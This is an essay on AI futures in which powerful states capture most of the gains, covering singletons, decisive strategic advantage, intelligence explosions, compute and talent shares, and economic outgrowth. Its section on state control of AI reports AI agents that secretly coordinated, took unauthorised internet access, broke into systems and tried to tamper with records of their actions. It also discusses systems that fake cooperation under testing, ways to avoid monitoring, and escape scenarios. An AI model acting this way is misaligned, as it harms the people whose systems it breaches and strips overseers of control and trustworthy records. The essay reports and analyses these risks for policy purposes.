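# Planning for AI Futures in Which Governments, Not a Single Agent, Capture Most of the Gains

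## What it means for governments to capture the gains

Artificial intelligence could make some countries much richer and stronger than others. In one family of futures, a few large states get most of the benefit from advanced AI, and none of them governs the world. The United States and China are the usual candidates. People who plan for this inequality have often assumed instead that a single AI system or government would control everything. In a world with several powerful states, there would still be borders, rival armies and trade disputes, and some countries would have gained very little. Most of the familiar problems of international politics would remain, but the differences in strength between countries would be far larger.

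This description doesn't specify what a government would have to gain, or how far ahead of the others a state could get before it effectively governed everyone.

### Income, capability and control

A state can gain income from AI through tariffs, returns on shares it owns, and taxes on AI companies and businesses that use their products. It can gain capability, meaning better weapons, better intelligence work, and faster science. It can also gain control over how people use AI, for example by deciding who may buy advanced chips or which models a company may release. A state can have one of these gains without the others, though people who talk about "winning the AI race" tend to treat them as the same.

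The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, adapted from a book of July 2026, argues that the United States and China will not necessarily benefit most economically, even though they lead in frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Growth also depends on how widely firms and workers adopt the technology. The essay cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. This is fairly weak evidence about income, since usage rates don't measure how much more users produce, but it makes it plausible that a country could profit from models that others built.

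The United States has had capable AI while the government's control over it was in dispute. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Part of the difficulty is that the government funds little of the research. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

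Governments can also gain control without income or ownership. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in Malaysia. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The US government doesn't own these data centres or collect their rent. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, in which case the government would have little actual control.

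Ten months earlier, Washington had instead given up some control over advanced chips while collecting money on them. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a rule that made it easier to license advanced chips for export to China. Within about a week of that rule, the government also imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere.

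Capability and control affect which states can coerce others more directly than income does. Income still matters because a rich state can usually buy capability later, if it has time and a willing seller.

### Singletons, hegemons and poles

"Singleton", the standard term for the point at which one party governs everyone, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

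A singleton is a much broader idea than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine (one far better than the best humans at nearly everything) that nobody could threaten or thwart. A moral code could also produce a singleton. Suppose enough people adopt a code that tells them to favour other followers. If followers can monitor compliance and punish breaches, holdouts will find it in their own interest to join, and the code may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, although nobody is in charge in the ordinary sense.

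A singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could also interfere very little: a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. The definition depends on what the agency *could* do, which matters a lot for the borderline cases below.

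In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, notes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a large enough lead in AI would confer one. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. An AI system or a state could wreck civilisation and itself without ever having been able to rule the world.

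The advantage is a means to a singleton, but either can occur without the other. A state might hold the advantage and decline to use it. A singleton might form through slow agreement among parties, none of which could have conquered the rest.

Scholars of international relations have older terms for less extreme situations. A hegemon is a state with political, economic and military predominance over others. It is usually distinguished from an empire because it shapes how other states behave abroad but leaves their internal affairs to them. Polarity is the number of states strong enough to shape the international order, so a system can be unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) treats American primacy after the Cold War as one of the most conspicuous features of world politics. But calling the world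 unipolar does not imply that the United States has built a worldwide empire, as the chapter *Unipolarity* (2012) notes in a volume edited by the same three scholars. The chapter also concedes that there is neither a powerful theory nor much evidence about how unipolar systems work, which is a reason for caution about any confident account of an AI hegemon.

Deciding which states count as poles takes judgement. An analysis from the Cato Institute argues that a state can be a pole without roughly matching the leading state. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted because they could influence the leading states' calculations in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. By that standard, a country with a small fraction of the leader's computing power might still be a pole.

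*Balance of power* refers to the theory that states protect themselves by keeping any one of them from growing strong enough to dominate the rest. They typically ally against the strongest state, although some side with it instead. A singleton would have no rivals able to balance against it.

### Leading countries and leading AI systems

All these terms apply to states. One can also ask how many separate AI systems hold power, and the answer need not match.

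Suppose one country is far ahead because its economy runs on many AI systems of varied ability that are better on average than those abroad. This resembles the Industrial Revolution, when Britain had better machines in general and no single machine mattered much. Countries in this situation would have reasons to trade and negotiate, and possibly to conquer, and the systems of a conquered country would keep some influence. Now suppose each country depends on one or two systems, and the leading country's best system is far better than any other. Whoever controls that system more or less controls the country, and if nobody controls it, the system itself holds the country's lead.

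Past concentration among countries or companies does not show that power will concentrate in a single AI. That conclusion needs a separate argument, such as that running even one top system might be so expensive that only a few very rich owners could have one. So far, models have mostly been expensive to train but cheap to copy. However, if a million copies of one model share the same aims and flaws, it may be more accurate to count them as one distributed agent, in which case an economy full of AI workers could contain only a handful of agents.

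The United States today looks closer to the case with many systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, credits OpenAI with 19 of the notable models of 2025 and Google with 12, and other American firms released their own. The research group Epoch AI judges that most AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. But it says the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would move the country some way towards dependence on a few systems.

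### Four test cases

*The American nuclear monopoly.* From 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It was not a singleton, because it lacked the power to prevent threats to its supremacy. It could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. It also tried to put atomic weapons under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

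Whether the monopoly amounted to a decisive strategic advantage is harder to settle. One can imagine the United States attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while its opponent reeled. Against that, the early stockpile was tiny, bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, and the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody ran the experiment. At most, the United States had a possible advantage that it did not use, and the monopoly lasted four years. (Bostrom has argued that an AI in the same position might lack many of the reasons for restraint that humans have.)

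Some writers think economic growth alone could produce a country that makes 99% of world output and rules nobody else. That country would be the only pole by any economic measure, and presumably a hegemon whenever it chose to press other states. Its share of output doesn't settle whether it would also be a singleton, because Bostrom defines a singleton by its abilities. The country would be a singleton if it could block every threat and impose its will whenever it chose, even if it collected no taxes abroad and redrew no borders. It would not be one if other states kept something it couldn't overcome without unacceptable losses, such as nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike.

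*Two powers under a treaty that AI systems enforce.* Whether this is a singleton depends on what the treaty covers and whether the parties can leave. If the systems only count warheads or inspect data centres, and either party can expel them and accept the consequences, there are still two decision-makers at the top, and the treaty is an arms-control agreement with unusually good inspectors. If neither party can leave, amend the terms or build anything that would threaten the arrangement, and the enforcers can also bind every third country, the treaty comes close to Bostrom's self-enforcing code. If the enforcers could also settle questions of territory and taxation, it would be a singleton, even if the two powers were still separate states in name. The parties might drift from the looser version to the stricter one without a clear moment of decision, for instance by handing over more and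 more enforcement because each wants to be sure of the other.

A bloc of allies that acts as one can be a singleton even if its members differ, since a singleton need not be monolithic. If a rival outside the bloc can still resist it, the bloc is only one pole, and probably a stronger one than its largest member would be alone. If no outsider can resist, the answer depends on what the members can still do independently. Members that can veto decisions or leave with their own armies and chip factories remain separate agencies, so the top level still has several decision-makers. Once members have lost those options, the alliance is in substance a state, and it is a singleton if it dominates everyone else.

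These cases suggest a rough test. A future counts as one without a world government as long as some other state can refuse the leading power something important and survive. The test is imprecise about what counts as "important", but it focuses on whether states can exit or retaliate, which is more informative than their shares of output.

### Compute, models and talent in 2026

Two countries are far ahead of all others by the broadest measures. The table combines Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* for compute, Stanford's count of notable models, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* for researchers.

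| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable models of 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |
| Workplace of elite AI researchers, 2025 cohort (Carnegie Endowment) | 34% | 41% | about 25% |

The model count comes from a hand-picked list and does not account for the quality of each model. The two countries were close on quality in March 2026, when the top American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

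The talent figures have changed fastest. In 2022, 46% of elite AI researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China. Carnegie researchers tracked more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference, and counted them by where they work. China's rise comes almost entirely from its own graduates. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* calculates from the same data that 97% of those working in China took their first degree there, compared with 34% for the United States. The United States therefore depends on continued immigration to keep its position. Stanford HAI, which counts AI researchers and developers more broadly, still finds more of them in the United States than anywhere else, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Conference papers are an imperfect measure of who can build a frontier model, since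 companies may keep their best work secret.

The American lead in compute is large and has probably grown. According to Epoch AI's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States accounted for 60 to 63% of new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An older Epoch AI figure that still circulates gave the United States about 75% and China 15% in May 2025. That figure measured the performance of computing clusters, so a later figure of 10% for China is not by itself evidence of a decline.

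China's share also depends on whether one counts chips by owner, location or user. By ownership, it was just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Counting by use gives a higher share. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely. That would be around a sixth of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, but this share is very rough because the two totals may not refer to the same date and ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

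The rest of the world has little compute, but both leaders depend on a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Private companies, not the government, own most of the American share. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so the US government gets access to most of it through contracts, taxes and law.

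## The view that a single controlling agent is the future to plan for

Some people who plan for advanced AI think a world of competing states is temporary. They think governments may gain a great deal from AI for some years, but that one agent will eventually control everything. That agent could be a government or an AI system, and in their view the long-term future depends mostly on which it is and what its goals are.

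The argument has four steps. First, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and progress becomes so fast that a small lead turns into a large one. Second, that lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could take over the world. Third, the holder uses that advantage. Fourth, it makes its position permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to states in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the one from nuclear weapons and thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

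### How a small lead could become a large one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems that enlarge it again. The process has partly begun. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

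New ideas also get harder to find, so a bigger workforce might only keep progress steady. Researchers summarise the balance between these two effects as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation.

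Such a speed-up would make a lead of a few months matter much more. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If progress were ten times faster, a country seven months behind would lack what takes almost six years to develop at today's pace. Six years ago the best language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers.

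The gap may already be wider in abilities useful for coercion. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. It scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On hard cybersecurity problems, the scores were roughly 32% and 71%.

Bottlenecks could still prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Another possible bottleneck is that large training runs take three months or more.

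Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a mathematical difficulty with models in which AI capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ. If p is above 1, A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Nobody expects A to become infinite, but these models predict extreme growth for as long as they apply. Ord points out that AI improves in rounds, because each system has to be built and tested before it can help with the next. For A to pass every finite level before a fixed date, the rounds would have to become arbitrarily short, which he thinks is very unlikely. He finds it plausible that growth will instead speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue for a while at a very fast exponential rate, and then level off.

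Ord agrees that the process would widen the leader's gap over a rival a few months behind. But if growth levels off, the rival may catch up. If two countries followed the same path seven months apart, they would be very unequal while both were still growing, but nearly equal once both reached the plateau. The leader would have a limited time, perhaps a short one, to use its advantage. The advantage would last longer if the leader's plateau were higher, for example because it had far more chips.

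### Gradual progress and rivals close behind

A common objection is that technological progress is usually continuous and spread across many groups, who trade with, copy and spy on each other, so it would be strange for one project to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slower transition makes a world with several powers more likely, because developers can license their systems widely and competitors have time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has today's AI, but not one whose systems are only slightly worse than the leader's.

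Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in 2019 that gradual progress could still yield a decisive advantage. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during industrialisation could have conquered the world, but that none did because machines and know-how leaked abroad too quickly. At the faster pace, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also doubted that leaks and espionage would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

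A few months later Kokotajlo found that his argument had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If two cars join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate identically, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Public discoveries are like that wind because they help both projects. A leader that relies mostly on public ideas would therefore find it hard to keep a three-year lead while everyone sped up. Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead could be decisive, but he no longer had a good argument that a leader would keep one.

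This correction weakens the case for a company more than the case for a country. Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo was answering, agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller groups could. A country with most of the leading laboratories produces a much larger share of the world's progress than any one laboratory, so less of its progress comes from the "wind".

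The leader can also reduce what it shares. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had used distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to extract capabilities from advanced American models, as reported in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suspect that distillation contributes significantly to Chinese capabilities, and note that American companies could act against it. The companies have begun to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter defences and the loss of rented chips could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. So the United States already has a lead within Kokotajlo's range. We can't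 yet tell whether that lead would last through a period of very fast progress, because there hasn't been one.

### Would a large lead be enough to dominate?

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), believers in a decisive advantage expect AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. To gain it, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold.

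A conqueror also needs more than research. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies very much, because experiments and new supply chains take time. A country could have designs years ahead of its rivals' and still lack the factories to build them before the rivals caught up. The step from a research lead to conquest is probably the weakest in the argument when the rival has nuclear weapons. A much smaller lead might be enough against a country without them, but a state that can dominate only such countries is a hegemon, not a singleton.

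### Would a state that could dominate choose to?

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 offers some reassurance, though it may never have been large enough to be a real test. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is more pessimistic, calling it implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench their influence. A government that declined to use its advantage would have to trust whoever held it next.

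Domination can also happen without conquest. Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, particularly in technologies that matter to its security. A government with no interest in ruling foreigners might still disable their most advanced AI projects because it feared an accident or an attack. If it could keep doing so indefinitely, and could also impose its will on other matters, it would have created a singleton for defensive reasons. This seems considerably more likely than a deliberate plan to rule the world.

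Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, their word for using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They identify two difficulties. Any penalty for breaking a promise may look trivial beside the gains from domination. Intentions also change, because officials are replaced and power may change those who stay. If each new government had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that five in a row would do so would be only 59%.

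A state could try to remove the temptation through what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", which are actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible afterwards. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which the winner uses its superintelligence to give up its own advantage and share influence among all people. Complete reassurance may not be necessary, because rivals who doubt that domination is possible, or who expect to catch up later, need less persuading not to start a war. But their doubts wouldn't restrain a government that had the advantage.

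### Why a singleton might be the long-run outcome

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A decisive lead is only one route. He also points to a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continued far enough, it would end with a single order. Better surveillance, lie detection and communication could make such an order easier to build. Arms races and other global problems might persuade people that they need one, especially after a catastrophe, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after world wars.

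The trend is weaker evidence than it first appears. Large empires have often broken up, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 countries in 1945 to 193, largely because colonies became independent. International organisations have multiplied since then, but they rarely compel a powerful member to do anything it strongly opposes. Bostrom himself mentions that cryptography could make central control harder. Independent settlements in space would also prevent a government of Earth from being a singleton.

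A stronger argument is that a singleton could be permanent. States rise and fall, but a singleton with good enough surveillance and control over people's minds might prevent every internal challenge. It would also have no foreign rivals to overtake it, and its subjects would have no other country to flee to. If a singleton can form but never end, even a small chance of formation adds up over time. At 1% per decade, a singleton would become more likely than not after about seven centuries. But the chance of one forming within the first hundred years would be only about 10%, so one can accept Bostrom's conclusion and still think that competing states are the right thing to plan for this century.

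The case for expecting a singleton soon depends on the faster route, through AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives the first superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and predicts a stable outcome soon after. It estimates a 17% chance of control by one nation, 25% of a lasting balance among several, and 58% of existential catastrophe, mostly through AI takeover. These numbers are personal judgements. Most of the paper's "multipolar" scenarios end with a joint superintelligence project or a treaty that AI systems enforce, so the forecast leaves little chance of an ordinary world of independent rivals. A project or treaty that no country could leave might well be a singleton too.

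### States must control their own AI

States can gain most from AI only if each winning state controls its own systems, a condition that people often leave unstated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy under its own command. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might sit at the top of that hierarchy instead, and the government that built it would have gained nothing.

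A government might not notice in time that it lacked control. Training rewards an AI system for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A system that shares its operators' goals and one that cooperates only because it might be tested could look alike until the second had a chance to act differently. Frontier systems can now often detect tests, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

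Loss of control doesn't have to produce a single controlling agent. Systems in several countries might escape and then compete or bargain with one another. They might even escape for similar reasons, since developers use similar training methods. Rivalry between states wouldn't necessarily limit the damage, because it would give an escaping system more potential accomplices. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

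The incidents of 2026 show that control over current systems is imperfect. Chan and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with records of their actions. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

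METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published two reviews in October 2026. In one, its testers found several ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. The other examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reasoning is a problem for plans built around powerful states, because as systems become more capable, states could gain more from them but can rely less on their limitations.

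### Two models of risk

The singleton-based and state-centred models lead people to watch for different things, although the same crisis could fit both. The timescales in the table are rough.

| | Singleton-based model | State-centred model |
|---|---|---|
| Who the threat is | An AI system outside human control, or whoever first gains a decisive advantage | Rival governments, one's own government, and the people who direct their AI |
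| What catastrophe looks like | Takeover, probably permanent; possibly human extinction | War between major powers, coercion of weaker countries, or entrenched tyranny |
| How fast it comes | Months to a few years, with little chance to correct mistakes | Years to decades, although a war could begin within days |
| Warning signs | AI does nearly all AI research; progress accelerates sharply; systems evade monitoring; a project becomes unusually secret | Threats against data centres; widening military gaps; pressure on dependent countries; weaker courts and elections |
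| Safeguards that help | Research on aligning AI with human aims; monitoring and containment; limits on the pace of development | Credible restraint; arms control; wide access to chips and models; legal checks on leaders |

Work on alignment and control belongs in both plans, because a state cannot keep a promise of restraint if it cannot control the AI systems involved. So does better information about automated AI research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast it is improving and what goes wrong internally. A regulator could use those reports to catch an intelligence explosion early, and a legislature could use them to notice one agency or company becoming too powerful. If governments shared some of this information in a verifiable form, rivals would have less reason to assume the worst about a secret project.

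Preventing any one party, human or AI, from gaining overwhelming power is useful. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rejects the assumption that everything depends on alignment, and treats takeover as a danger both from AI and from the humans who control superintelligence. It recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It also argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, when nobody yet knows who would win.

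Other safeguards reduce one danger but increase the other. Spreading access makes it harder for one state to dominate, but it also means more systems to control and more people who could misuse them. Putting all frontier development in one closely guarded project would make it easier to slow down, but it would also create the concentration of power that other states fear. Protecting models against theft keeps dangerous systems away from criminals and makes it harder for the models to escape, but it also removes one way for rivals to stay close behind.

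## The view that one country could outgrow all the others

A country with a large lead in AI could end up with almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone or taking territory, if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He thinks the country that leads in AI, probably the United States or China, could produce more than 99% of world output. He calls the argument speculative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

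### How a modest lead could become overwhelming

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, meaning by a similar percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. After fifty years of 2% annual growth in both countries, each economy would be about 2.7 times as large, and the American economy would still be about eight times the size of Britain's.

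Davidson expects this pattern to break once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country today can spend its income on machines and research, but it can't quickly add workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could spend its income on AI workers and robots, which would produce more income to spend on still more of them, and the growth rate itself would rise. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest.

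Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/600. The larger one then starts with 10% growth a year and the smaller one with 6.7%.

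| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Time until the larger economy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5 years |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% | 18 days |

The larger economy passes 99% about 18 days after the last row. The formula makes its output infinite in year 10, so the formula can describe growth only until something runs short. The smaller economy grows throughout, nearly tripling, and follows the same path as the larger one five years behind.

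This constant lead in time makes it easier to see how much growth must accelerate for the argument to work. If one country is L years ahead of another on the same path, and growth has settled at one doubling every d years, the leader's economy is 2^(L/d) times as large. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and produces over 99% of the two countries' combined output. He thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

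The argument holds even if growth never becomes infinite. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a fixed date, for example when the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size. The larger economy's share would still approach 100%, only more slowly. If growth accelerated and then settled at a constant rate, the share would level off. For example, if both economies doubled every year, a leader five years ahead would be 32 times as large as the other and produce 97% of their combined output.

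The example leaves out trade, copying and war, and it treats output as a single good, although a real economy needs roads, chips and solar panels in the right proportions. It also overstates the importance of borders. If the economy of 60 split into two countries that kept trading and sharing inventions, production might continue as before, but the formula would cut each half's growth rate to 5%.

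### Trade and foreign suppliers

Davidson thinks that, because of trade, the size that matters is usually that of a trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries continued to trade with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Only a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest.

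He doubts that the United States could raise its share of world output above half by negotiating favourable trade terms with each country. It produces a quarter of world output and would decline if it refused to trade, so it couldn't credibly threaten to refuse. A century of trade also hasn't given it a majority of world output.

AI itself might lift a country past half of world output. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from a quarter to about 73%. The same rise would take China from a fifth to two thirds. The precedent is a weak guide because Britain's rise took four centuries, much of it before industrialisation, and still left 92% of world output elsewhere. A similar rise for the US or China would require most of the world's production to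 move to one country.

A bloc of allies starts closer to outgrowing the rest of the world than any single country does. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. On those figures, losing Canada alone would take the bloc below half, so unless AI had already raised the bloc's share, it would have to keep nearly every member until it had outgrown everyone else.

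No country or bloc makes everything it needs. To replace ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines that print advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, and supposes that it would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half of what remained. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

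This reply is doubtful in assuming that both sides would lose equally. ASML and TSMC are outside the United States, so a break might hurt the leader more than the countries that kept access to them. An irreplaceable supplier could also wait a few months and work with the country in second place. That option is worth much less if the second-placed country is years behind, or if the leader can sabotage that country's AI projects.

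### Copying by countries that are behind

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries can copy the leader. A country behind the technological frontier can adopt what others have discovered instead of making the discoveries itself. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades this way. Copying shortens the follower's delay in the formula, and the argument depends on that delay staying constant.

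Preventing other countries from copying the technology would be very hard. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Companies that sell access to their models also risk distillation, in which others train their own models on the outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it was built.

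The larger problem is that the leading country's companies would want to sell their technology abroad. Suppose American firms have AI that can design excellent robots. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries, so the firms would earn a great deal by teaching German workers to build the robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too, where the government could tax the output. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might even keep most of the profit. Each sale would make the United States richer but reduce its future share of world output, because the buyer's country would learn how to make the technology. To protect that share, the US government would have to ban sales that American companies and their customers wanted, and the business might go to Chinese AI instead.

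In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's argument, critics replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because few or no humans would know the important secrets and foreign governments would have hardly anyone to bribe or recruit. They also made Kokotajlo's point that copying might not speed up as much as research. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, a copy that took human engineers six months to make would be behind by fifty years of normal progress.

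This argument is good if other countries have only human engineers. It is much weaker if they have nearly as capable AI of their own, or access to the leader's. Imitators have clues that inventors lack, so it isn't obvious why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. Most technology may also spread through ordinary sales and publications, with spying accounting for only a small part. If AI research levelled off, followers could obtain similar systems while the leader was still building factories. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the leader could use a few months of better software to build most of the world's useful machines before followers caught up. RAND similarly asks when early leads become durable dominance and when they bring only temporary gains.

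A single company could avoid some of these problems, since it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals. Davidson imagines a company that has $1 trillion of machines and nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. The company's machines would have to double every month to overtake that, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He expects physical capital to double only about once a year just after AGI arrives. He later decided that the scenario should start at the end of a rapid burst of software progress, when AI would be more capable. This made the company's success more plausible to him, though he still thinks it unlikely.

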